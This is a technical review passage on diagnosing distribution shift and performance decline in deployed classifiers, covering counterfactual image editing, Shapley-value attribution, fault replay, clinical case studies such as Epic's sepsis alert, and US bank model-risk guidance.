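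The second condition matters even more. Suppose the generator erases the signs of pneumonia from 10 of 100 positive images. A perfect classifier would then appear to miss 10 cases, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the misses to the scanner. This error is plausible in the PadChest data because pneumonia was three times as common in one scanner group as in the other and the generator had no pneumonia labels, so it could have learned signs of pneumonia as part of a scanner's style. Stammel and colleagues did not measure whether the generated images kept the signs of disease, and they leave review by radiologists to future work.

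In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) measured this for pleural effusion. They used four generators, including their own, RadCF, to change the patient's sex in X-rays, and judged the results with separate classifiers.

| Generator | Sex changed as requested | Effusion status kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical variational autoencoder | 98% | 67% |
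| Latent diffusion | 74% | 85% |
| Image-space flow | 82% | 89% |
| RadCF | 96% | 81% |

The first generator, from the same family as the one Stammel and colleagues used, altered the apparent disease status in 33% of the images. Noise in the effusion classifiers used as judges could explain some of these changes, since their AUROCs were only 0.86 and 0.81. But when the same generator was set to change patients' ages, which seems to have barely altered the images, the effusion status stayed the same in 96% of cases. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes.

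The figure may still make Stammel and colleagues' generator look worse than it is. Xing and colleagues gave their generator an extra round of training that rewarded it when a set of classifiers detected the intended attributes in its images. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this step can exaggerate attributes that should stay fixed, and Stammel and colleagues describe no such step.

Other kinds of image have similar problems. None of the generators in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) adequately preserved the volumes of brain regions they were supposed to leave unchanged. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) asked four clinically trained readers whether edited and original retinal scans showed the same eye. When one editing method was tuned only for realism and for making the requested change, the readers more often thought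 the eyes were different. Tuning it to preserve identity as well reduced realism only slightly.

Imperfect images can still expose a shortcut if the analyst has a suitable baseline. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which the direction of the X-ray beam was increasingly associated with the disease. They then changed only the apparent beam direction in the test images. The share of diagnoses that flipped rose from 11% with no association to 47% with the strongest. AUROC on real images did not reveal the problem, staying between 0.72 and 0.84 across the ten classifiers. Since all ten were tested with the same kind of edit, flaws in the images cannot easily explain the increase.

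### Editing images with text prompts

Some tools edit an image from a text prompt instead of a causal graph. The edit can change more than the user asked for, because the generator has learned which findings tend to occur together. In *RoentMod* (2025), Cooke, Jung and colleagues added diseases to chest X-rays this way, and radiologists judged 93% of the results realistic. But an unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images for most of the other diseases. Adding one disease also raised classifiers' predictions for others. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, but some of those predictions may have been correct, because the edits may have added those diseases too.

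*RadEdit*, by Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), limits such side effects with two masks, one for the area to edit and one for the area to keep. This suits changes to a disease or a medical device better than a change of scanner, which affects the whole image.

Pérez-García and colleagues ran one of their tests on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with a chest drain. A classifier may learn to look for the drain, and would then raise a false alarm for a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain. The real test data contained only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, too few for reweighting to help much. The team produced 628 more by erasing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain. A classifier that was 93% accurate on the real test data was right about only 18% of the edited images.

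Another test used a COVID-19 classifier whose positive training cases came from different hospitals than its negative ones. It was 99.1% accurate on real images, but after the researchers erased the signs of COVID-19 and left the hospital's markings, it correctly labeled only 5.5% of patients as negative.

A poor edit could also cause such a drop, as Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge. To check, they tested second classifiers trained on better data, which correctly classified 82% of the edited pneumothorax images and 76% of the edited COVID-19 images. This is good evidence that the first classifiers relied on shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about how often they would fail in a hospital, because every edited image in these two tests was a negative case, so a classifier that never detected either disease would have scored 100%.

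Masks do not prevent every unwanted change either. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate patients' ages from chest X-rays. The estimates had a correlation with true age of 0.89 for real images, but 0.48 after RadEdit changed the disease. They gave RadEdit approximate masks for each disease, so masks drawn for each patient might have worked better.

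## Finding the cause of a shift or a fall in performance

In a causal stress test, an analyst changes one mechanism and measures the effect on the classifier. After a real fall in performance, a hospital or bank knows the effect but has to work out which mechanisms changed, and often several changed at once. This is easiest when the true outcomes are known for both the reference data and the live data.

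### Swapping mechanisms one at a time

Suppose a classifier predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the reference data, one patient in five is over 65. The classifier misclassifies 10% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones, so its overall error rate is 12%. A year later, half of the patients are over 65, and a change in the older patients' care has altered how often they return. The classifier still misclassifies 10% of the younger patients but now misclassifies 30% of the older ones, so its overall error rate is 20%.

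The hospital can calculate the error rate for every combination of old and new:

| | Old care | New care |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of patients | 12% | 14% |
| New mix of patients | 15% | 20% |

If the mix changes first, it adds 3 percentage points and the change in care adds 5. If care changes first, it adds 2 points and the change in mix adds 6. Each change does more damage when it comes second, so the split depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

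Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over all the orders. The mix gets (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 points and the change in care gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. These averages are called Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members, and SHAP is based on them. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism d is

(1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {d}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

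Here S runs over every set of the other mechanisms, and |S| is the number of mechanisms in it. V(S) is the change in average loss when only the mechanisms in S take their new form, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The shares always add up to the total change. A mechanism gets a share of zero if it did not change or if its change made no difference to performance. A share can be negative if the change helped the classifier.

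Nobody has records of patients with the new mix and the old care, so Zhang and colleagues imitate them by importance weighting the reference cases. The weight for a mechanism measures how much more likely a variable's value is in the live data than in the reference data, given the variable's direct causes. To estimate it, they train one domain classifier on the variable and its causes and another on the causes alone, then divide the first classifier's odds by the second's. To swap several mechanisms at once, they multiply the weights. The reference data must contain every kind of case that occurs in the live data. The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism and passes a million at 20, so the method relies on approximations for large graphs.

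The causal graph lists the mechanisms that could have changed. If patients get older, everything that depends on age changes too, and a method that looked at each variable separately would identify all of them as causes. A method that uses the right graph identifies only the mechanism for age. But the fall in performance cannot show which graph is right. Zhang and colleagues give two simple models, one in which X causes Y and the average of X shifts, and one in which Y causes X and the average of Y shifts. The squared error of a linear prediction changes by exactly the same amount in both.

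When given a reversed graph for simulated data in which only the link from X to Y had changed, the method divided the attribution between two mechanisms. An attribution to several mechanisms may therefore mean that several of them changed, or that one arrow in the graph points the wrong way.

When given the correct graph, the method usually identified the mechanisms that had changed. Zhang and colleagues altered between one and six mechanisms in generated images of faces and checked whether the method attributed the largest shares of the fall in performance to them. On average, it did so for 72% to 100% of the altered mechanisms, depending on how many had changed. Some of those it missed probably had not harmed performance. In another simulation, a rival procedure based on SHAP failed because it can attribute a fall only to the inputs, so it could not detect a change in the mechanism that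 produces the outcome.

The method needs a lot of data. In a simulation with a single input, the correct share for the change in the link between input and outcome was 0.17. The typical error of the estimate was 0.18 with 1,000 cases, 0.12 with 10,000 and about 0.04 with 50,000.

This makes the paper's main hospital example less convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care on patients from the American Midwest, deliberately leaving out many of the older ones. They then considered a hypothetical deployment in the South, with records of only 250 patients from there. The Brier score worsened by 0.037, and the method attributed 30% of that to age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the fall in performance shrank by 37%. Age was part of the cause, because they had created the age difference, but the two regions also differed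 in other ways, so its correct share is unknown.

### Splitting the fall without a full graph

A hospital without a trustworthy causal graph can still separate a change in P(X) from a change in P(Y|X). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the two periods on the kinds of case that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the reference and live data, they define a shared mix as

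s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the readmission example, the shared mix is about 68% younger and 32% older patients. The method moves from the old situation to the new one in three steps:

1. Change the mix from the reference mix to the shared one and keep the old P(Y|X). This adds 1.17 percentage points to the error rate.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the new P(Y|X). This adds 3.17 points.
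3. Change the mix from the shared one to the live one and keep the new P(Y|X). This adds 3.66 points.

The same eight-point rise now has three different breakdowns:

| | Due to the mix | Due to the change in care |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Shapley values | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Shared mix | 4.8 | 3.2 |

These are all valid ways to divide the joint effect of the two changes, but they give different results, so a hospital that tracks its attributions over time should stick to one method.

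Using the shared mix makes a handful of rare cases less likely to dominate the estimate, as the ten patients with weights of 50 did in the earlier example. When the reference and live samples are the same size, each case's weight is the probability, according to a domain classifier, that the case came from the other sample, so no weight can exceed 1.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia, without education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a change in P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to a change in the mix of inputs. When they added education to the inputs and retrained the classifier on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland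 rose to 70%.

Here a large P(Y|X) term led to a useful repair, but it is easy to misread. The term can be large without any change in how education affects employment. Maryland had more educated people, and education was not one of the classifier's inputs. Barboza and colleagues' earlier result about hidden common causes also applies here, because a change in an unrecorded variable can look like a change in the relationship between the recorded ones.

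In another test, the training data contained nobody over 25. The method attributed 17.2 points of the fall to people who were rare or absent in the training data and almost nothing to P(Y|X). This was correct, but the method could compare P(Y|X) only among people aged 25 or under. If P(Y|X) had also changed for older people, the method would have attributed the resulting fall to the change in the mix of people.

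Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the existing data when the first term is large, and collecting new data on unfamiliar cases when the third is large. Their results don't follow this rule closely. When young people were merely too common in the training data, the third term was the largest, at 5.2 points against 2.0 for the first, yet reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. They acknowledge that the division between the two terms for the mix can be somewhat arbitrary, and it may be safer to add them together.

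The split can also help explain why a remedy failed. Domain-adversarial training makes a neural network's internal features similar for old and new data. On satellite images, it cut the accuracy lost to changes in the mix of features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the accuracy lost to changes in the link between features and labels rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the network was barely more accurate on new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

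### Finding the patients who are worst affected

Average performance can hide a serious decline for one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called SHIFT that looks for such groups first and then for the causes. It needs labels from both the original and new settings but no causal graph.

The hospital first chooses the smallest subgroup it cares about, such as 5% of patients, and the largest rise in the error rate it will accept in any subgroup at least that large. One test then checks whether the change in the mix of inputs has raised any such subgroup's error rate by more than that limit, and another checks whether the change in P(Y|X) has. Some subgroup will always look bad by chance, so Singh and colleagues use one part of the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected and a separate part to measure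 its decline.

If either test finds a problem, SHIFT checks variables, singly or in related groups, to see whether a change in each alone could account for the decline in every large subgroup. It eliminates those that could not, and the rest remain as possible explanations. In large samples, the true explanation has at least a 95% chance of remaining, provided that it was among the candidates checked.

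A variable can stay on the list of possible causes because it caused the decline, or because there were too few cases to rule it out. A small hospital may therefore get a long list that is of little use in finding the cause. If nobody recorded the true cause, none of the variables on the list caused the decline.

Even the search for subgroups needs thousands of labelled cases. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, a change in P(Y|X) affected only people with extreme values of one input. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests.

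The most persuasive result comes from a readmission model that Singh and colleagues moved from an academic hospital to one that serves many uninsured or low-income patients. They had about 7,000 patients from each. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of patients at the new hospital. The number of earlier emergency visits seemed the most likely source of both the change in the patient mix and the change in P(Y|X). When the same variable is implicated in both, its definition may have changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records in different ways. After they corrected this, the change in the mix no longer produced a significant decline in any subgroup.

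The researchers used the statistics to decide where to look and could then see the pipeline fault, which the statistics alone did not prove. A hospital that had retrained the model instead might have recovered some of the accuracy without finding out that the meaning of its visit counts had changed.

SHIFT can also help limit an update to part of a model. A classifier that predicts who has public health insurance lost 13.7 points of accuracy when Singh and colleagues moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana. Using SHIFT, they traced the decline to demographic variables in a subgroup of about half the population. Updating the classifier for that subgroup alone, with only those variables, gave an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it completely and 0.692 for leaving it unchanged. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the evidence that the narrower update predicts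 better is weak.

### Replaying faults when labels are missing

None of these methods can be used until outcomes are known. Without outcomes, the same change in the inputs can have opposite meanings, as in the earlier example of a music-streaming service whose recorded listening falls.

Suppose that 80% of subscribers are active listeners, of whom 10% will cancel, and 20% are inactive, of whom 70% will cancel. The classifier predicts that only the inactive ones will cancel, so it is correct for 86% of subscribers. Then the share recorded as inactive jumps to 60%. Either many people have stopped listening and become as likely to cancel as other inactive subscribers, or a failed join has set half of all activity counts to zero.

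Importance weighting assumes that people have changed, so it gives inactive subscribers in the reference data more weight. *Optimal transport* assumes that only the recording has changed. It pairs each live case with a reference case, minimizing the total distance between paired cases, and then gives the live case the label of its reference case. Most of the newly inactive subscribers therefore get the labels of active ones.

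| | People stop listening | The join fails |
|---|---|---|
| Share recorded as inactive | 60% | 60% |
| Share who will cancel | 46% | 22% |
| True accuracy | 78% | 54% |
| Estimate from importance weighting | 78% | 78% |
| Estimate from optimal transport | 54% | 54% |

The recorded data are the same in both columns, so each method gives the same estimate for both. Each estimate is right for one column and badly wrong for the other.

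Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in real subscription records. They measured performance by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table shows the average error in estimating F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
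| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate, perhaps because the two effects partly cancelled out. Assuming no change would be a poor policy in general, but this result shows how much worse the wrong assumption can make an estimate.

The way out is to use information that the classifier's inputs do not contain. Many data systems already log whether a join succeeded for each record, or how old a stored table was when the classifier used it. The method of Leest and colleagues uses these logs to replay the changes on labelled reference data:

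1. Compare the logs from the two periods to find the faults.
2. Reproduce each fault in the reference data. If an extra 50% of joins now fail, erase the joined values for a random half of the reference cases and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Weight the reference cases to resemble the current population, using only variables that the faults have not touched, such as age or country.
4. Run the classifier on the altered data and score it against the known outcomes. This estimates its current performance.
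5. Repeat step 4 with one fault removed. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

Some faults take more work to reproduce. If a table has not updated for a week, the analyst has to retrieve a week-old version of the data for each reference case. If the translation of payment-method codes has changed, the analyst can learn the new translation from live records that contain both the original code and the result.

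Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve public benchmark datasets, the streaming subscriptions, taxi journeys and loans. The populations already differed between the reference and live data, and the researchers inserted the faults. These are the average errors in F1, multiplied by 100, for the three sources with yes-or-no outcomes:

| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Replay faults and reweight |
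|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Benchmarks, changed coding | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Subscriptions, stale data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Subscriptions, changed coding | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Loans, changed coding | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

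Replaying both kinds of change gave the most accurate estimates for the benchmarks and the subscriptions, but the error of seven or eight points for the subscriptions could still hide a serious decline. For loans, it estimated F1 no better than assuming no change did, but it estimated accuracy much better, with an error of about 1.5 points compared with 6.7 or more.

The reweighting also improved the estimates of the gain from each repair, for every combination of dataset, fault and performance measure. A fault that corrupts a field used mainly for older customers matters more when there are more older customers.

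These tests favoured the method because the researchers knew exactly which faults they had inserted and had the logs to reproduce them. In a further experiment, they inserted four faults at once and let the method use only some of them. Errors grew as more faults went unidentified, but the average error was lower than that of importance weighting even with only one of the four identified.

### Twelve weeks of a subscription service

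Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring for the subscription classifier, with five faults at various times and outcomes that arrived 37 days late. The most valuable repairs could not be identified from the size of the faults alone. In week 6, the most valuable repair was to the coding of payment methods. The join to the customers' profiles was failing for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have gained little.

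In week 9, correcting a change in currency units was by far the best repair. The replay identified this repair, but without reweighting for the current population, the replay would have predicted a slight loss from it. In week 12, although updating the out-of-date listening data was right in itself, it would have lowered F1 because precision would have risen by less than recall fell.

In week 8, performance collapsed, but the estimate did not reflect it. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled in a week. The collapse was already in the data before the researchers inserted any faults, and they did not establish its cause. A change in P(Y|X), such as a competitor's offer that tempted all kinds of customer, could have caused it. Replaying faults and reweighting the inputs cannot reproduce such a change. The company would have learned of the collapse only when the outcomes arrived,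 more than five weeks later. The gap between estimated and measured performance would then have indicated a change that the method had not reproduced, as with other estimates made without labels.

A company with no useful logs can try a cruder diagnosis by running two monitors and seeing which raises an alarm first. Hindy and colleagues did this on their simulated aircraft, with one betting monitor on the camera images and another on the aircraft's position on the runway. When the camera degraded, the image monitor raised its alarm about 11 rounds before the position monitor, on average. At an unfamiliar airport, the position monitor raised its alarm first, by about six rounds. The first alarm indicated the right cause every time. But both monitors raised an alarm in both situations, so only the order distinguished the causes. A fault that nobody had planned for could have produced either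 order.

### A map of what could have changed

Replaying faults requires a list of possible faults, and no single team is likely to have a complete one. Data engineers know when a table was last updated, and the marketing department knows when it began sending offers to different customers. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping this knowledge in one causal graph.

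The map has three kinds of node. Some stand for data the system produces, such as a customer's activity count or predicted risk of leaving. Others stand for conditions that affect how the system produces the data, such as the age of a table or the version of a model. The rest stand for facts about the outside world, such as how much people actually listen. The map therefore separates actual listening from recorded listening, which an ordinary graph of the classifier's inputs does not.

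Suppose a company uses one model to predict which customers will leave and another to choose which offer each of them should get, and the chosen offers change noticeably. The team responsible for the offers starts with a simplified map of the whole system and calculates Shapley values to see which part contributed most to the change. If it was recorded activity, the data engineers open a more detailed map of their pipeline. They may then trace the change to a rise in errors when the system reads its activity logs, which would be a likely fault.

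If the change instead traces to the activity counts that first enter the pipeline, the engineers check the part of the map that covers the outside world. A service outage, for example, might explain why people listened less. If nothing on the map explains the change, the procedure reports that it cannot determine the cause. This is sensible because forcing a choice between the listed causes would produce a wrong answer whenever the real cause was missing.

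The maps are still a proposal, and Leest and colleagues list simulated experiments and trials in real companies as future work. To use a map fully, a company would have to trace each decision back through the models to individual records, but current tools mostly track whole tables or columns. Limited testing is common in the field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, record-keeping and similar controls for AI systems. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions.

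Even an incomplete map could be useful before anything goes wrong, because it would show engineers which joins, tables and versions to log. A company that starts logging only after a failure has no earlier records to compare with.

### Testing a diagnosis with a repair

Every attribution so far depends on an assumed model. If a method identifies the mechanism for age as a cause, it means that swapping this mechanism in the model accounts for part of the fall in performance. This does not prove that reversing the change in the real world would restore performance.

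A fault's Shapley value can differ from the accuracy gained by repairing it, even when the model is right. Suppose a stale table and a failed join both erase the same input. Either fault alone would lower the classifier's accuracy by 10 points, and both together lower it by the same amount. Shapley values assign 5 points to each fault, but an engineer who repairs only one recovers no accuracy. To decide what to repair, the company needs to know the gain from each repair and from combinations of repairs, which the replay method can estimate. Shapley values are better suited to summarising how the fall came about.

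Making the repair provides evidence that attribution cannot provide. Hindy and colleagues compared several repairs in their aircraft simulation. The table gives the mean squared error of the aircraft's estimated position and heading, which was 0.17 before anything changed.

| | Camera degrades | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain on all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
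| Repair meant for the other problem | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Correct repair | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The correct repair for the left column is a new camera, and for the right column it is retraining with extra weight on recent images. Replacing a working camera at a new airport achieved almost nothing. But retraining halved the error when the problem was a broken camera, presumably because the network learned to cope with bad images. An improvement after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct. An almost complete recovery is much stronger evidence, especially if other repairs have failed to achieve it.

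Timing can also mislead. If a hospital corrects its code in March and errors fall in April, the cause may be the end of the flu season. A controlled rollback avoids this problem. If the hospital suspects a recent update to the code that counts emergency visits, it could return to the old code for a random half of new patients and keep the update for the rest. Suppose the classifier then misclassifies 15% of 2,000 patients with the old code and 20% of 2,000 with the new code. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of a little over 2. Both halves contain a similar mix of patients in the same season, so patient mix and season are unlikely to explain the gap.

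The hospital could get a more precise answer from fewer patients by running both versions of the code on every patient and showing staff only one score. It could then compare each patient's outcome with both scores. Staff may still act on the score they see and change the outcome, which could favour one version, so the hospital should choose at random which score to show.

If the rollback removes only part of the fall, something else has changed as well. Unlike a software update, a change in a hospital's patients or in the viruses in circulation cannot be rolled back. For such causes, the hospital has to rely on comparisons, such as whether performance also fell at a similar hospital that the suspected change did not reach.

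## What failed in hospitals and lending, and what regulators require

Published accounts of failed classifiers seldom include the controlled comparisons needed to establish a cause. They usually describe what changed and what people noticed first, which is enough to ask whether a monitor or a stress test could have given a warning. The answers below benefit from hindsight, since the right test is much easier to pick after a failure.

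### A sepsis alert with two separate problems

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital's clinical AI committee decided to switch off Epic's sepsis alert. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* cites this case as an example when it advises clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their judgement. The first sign of a problem therefore seems to have been that staff noticed too many alerts.

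A monitor on the alert rate could probably have detected the change within days. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. In a hospital with 500 patients, chance alone would typically move the original 9% by only one or two percentage points. But if the monitor had used a population stability index based only on whether each patient had an alert, the index would have been 0.12, less than half the usual cut-off for a substantial change. An alert-rate monitor also could not have shown whether the increase came from false alerts or sicker patients.

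A stress test could have shown how the alert would fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a fever occurs in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. A classifier that flags every fever raises 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct, so its precision is 30%. If a virus raises the fever rate among patients without sepsis to 30%, the classifier raises 325 alerts and its precision falls to 12%, while its recall stays at 80%.

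Anyone could have done this calculation in 2019. The same letter notes that a new disease had already caused a model to fail, when Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu epidemic. But the hospital would have had to single out fever from many other inputs, and it would have needed a way to run Epic's proprietary model on altered records.

The alert already performed poorly before the pandemic. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, rarely found cases that staff had not already flagged, and often raised false alarms, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. That article links these results to the pandemic, but the data predate it. Some of the spurious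 alerts in April 2020 were probably of a kind the model had always produced.

A drift monitor would not have exposed this older problem. If the hospital had used 2018 as its reference period, the baseline recall would have been one-third, and the monitor would have raised an alarm only if recall fell further. To find the problem, the hospital needed to test the model on local patients with known outcomes and compare the results with a fixed minimum standard, ideally before staff saw the first alert.

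Such checks were up to each hospital. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017. The tool had not needed US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, and nobody was formally tracking its performance across sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of this variation may come from differences in method, such as whether a study evaluated every score or only the highest one in each patient's stay.

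### The replacement model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own records, whereas the first used the same coefficients everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but results varied widely between institutions, precision was low and there were many alerts. Precision can be low despite a high AUROC because sepsis is uncommon, like pneumonia in the earlier cough example.

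These results compare places rather than periods, so they do not show drift. Local training should reduce the mismatch between the developer's data and the hospital's, but it also lets each model learn local habits. The inputs include medications and procedures, which may reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. If a hospital later changed when its doctors give antibiotics, the model could lose accuracy even though the disease had not changed. It would be sensible to stress-test the link between antibiotic timing and sepsis, much as Subbaswamy and colleagues did with lactate test orders.

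### An infection model with a different data feed

Researchers at the University of Michigan also made one of the clearest attempts to separate changes in patients from changes in data systems. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that infects the gut, during a hospital stay. They had developed the model on records from a research database. For a year from July 2020, they ran it daily on a live data feed without showing the scores to staff, so the scores could not affect treatment. They then extracted the same year's records from the research database and scored those too.

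| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The first two columns differ only in the year, and the last two only in the source of the data. The AUROC rose by 0.005 with the change of year and fell by 0.016 with the switch to the live feed. Ötles and colleagues conclude that data infrastructure caused most of the decline.

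That conclusion holds only for AUROC, which may not have declined at all. The 95% interval for its total fall of 0.011 runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The Brier score clearly got worse, and about nine-tenths of that change came with the new year. Like the attributions in the previous section, the split between the steps also depends on their order. Averaging over both orders would require scores for 2019–20 patients from the live feed, but the feed did not exist then.

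This model, too, had a weakness from the start, because its outputs were far too high to be read as probabilities, although it could still rank patients. Only 0.6% of patients in 2019–20 caught the infection, so predicting a 0.6% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.006. The model's score was 0.163, yet Ötles and colleagues describe its calibration as fair. At a fixed threshold, precision fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so false alarms for each true case rose from about 27 to about 37.

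The researchers found the problem with the live feed through a planned comparison with the research database, not through an alarm. Records took between a day and a week to reach the research database, while the live feed was at most eight hours old and so missed anything staff entered later. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. Most patients whose scores differed greatly between the two sources had been in hospital during a long run of these failures.

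To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the values from the research database. Over the first half of the study, replacing the medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. No other replacement raised it by more than 0.005. From this, engineers knew to look at the code that combines old medication records with recent ones.

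A simple monitor could have found the differences in about a week by comparing each live record with its final version in the research database. Because both versions describe the same patient on the same day, a change in the mix of patients could not trigger it. If the old records included entry times, the researchers could also have found the differences before deployment with a stress test that deleted every value that would not have arrived in time and rescored the patients.

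### Mortgages that lenders no longer screened

A well-documented lending failure involved American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied loans from 1997 to 2006. During that time, lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors, who saw only certain facts about each borrower, such as the credit score. Lenders therefore had less reason to act on anything else they knew.

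Suppose half of the applicants with a given credit score have secure jobs, and 4% of that group would default. The other half have insecure jobs, and 20% would default. A careful lender approves only the first group, so 4% of its loans fail. A lender that ignores job security approves both groups, and 12% fail. A model trained on the careful lender's loans would still predict 4% for the second lender's loans.

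The recorded data on borrowers could look the same throughout, so a monitor on those inputs might never have raised an alarm. Defaults would have revealed the change, but only after a delay. Interest rates offered an earlier signal. Rajan, Seru and Vig found that lenders increasingly set rates using only the facts they reported to investors. An analyst could have measured this on the day of each loan, but a monitor of the model's inputs and scores would not normally track how lenders set rates.

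A stress test would have been harder to carry out. An analyst could have asked what would happen if lenders stopped screening, but could only have guessed the size of the effect, because the loan records contained neither the unreported facts nor the outcomes of refused applicants. House prices began to fall after 2006, which also raised defaults, so the change in screening explains only part of the later losses.

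### What US bank regulators ask for

In April 2026, US regulators replaced their main guidance on bank models, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for ongoing monitoring, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and a review of each model at least once a year.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adapted the full text for the banks it supervises. Under its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), banks were also to test models in "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations", try extreme inputs and vary several inputs at once. They were to repeat such checks after deployment. If outcomes fell outside the predicted range, they were to investigate whether the model had left out an important factor, the model had the wrong form or the miss was due to chance.

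The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the monitoring and the comparison with outcomes. Its examples of testing include trying a model on data from a different period, but not extreme scenarios. It drops the instruction to investigate causes. When performance deviates from expectations, banks should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. Following that advice could do harm if the problem is a pipeline fault.

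The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance covers ordinary classifiers but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

Even the older tests were not causal stress tests. Raising an applicant's income and recalculating the credit score shows how the model responds, but not whether people with that score will repay. The mortgage models could have passed such a test while lenders were abandoning their screening. The FDIC text did warn that a credit model that does not reflect changes in lending standards can lead to costly decisions before its declining performance becomes visible.

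### Economic stress tests

Banks ran stress tests long before anyone proposed causal stress tests for classifiers, but for a different purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* concerns the effect of stressful events on a bank's finances. In the supervisory version, the Federal Reserve chooses a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and uses its own models to project each bank's losses and determine whether the bank would have enough capital to survive.

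Those models assume links, for example between unemployment and defaults. The scenario changes unemployment but normally keeps the link fixed. A causal stress test can change the link, and it measures the classifier's errors instead of the bank's losses. A bank could therefore pass its economic stress test with a default model that was about to fail, or have an accurate default model but too little capital.

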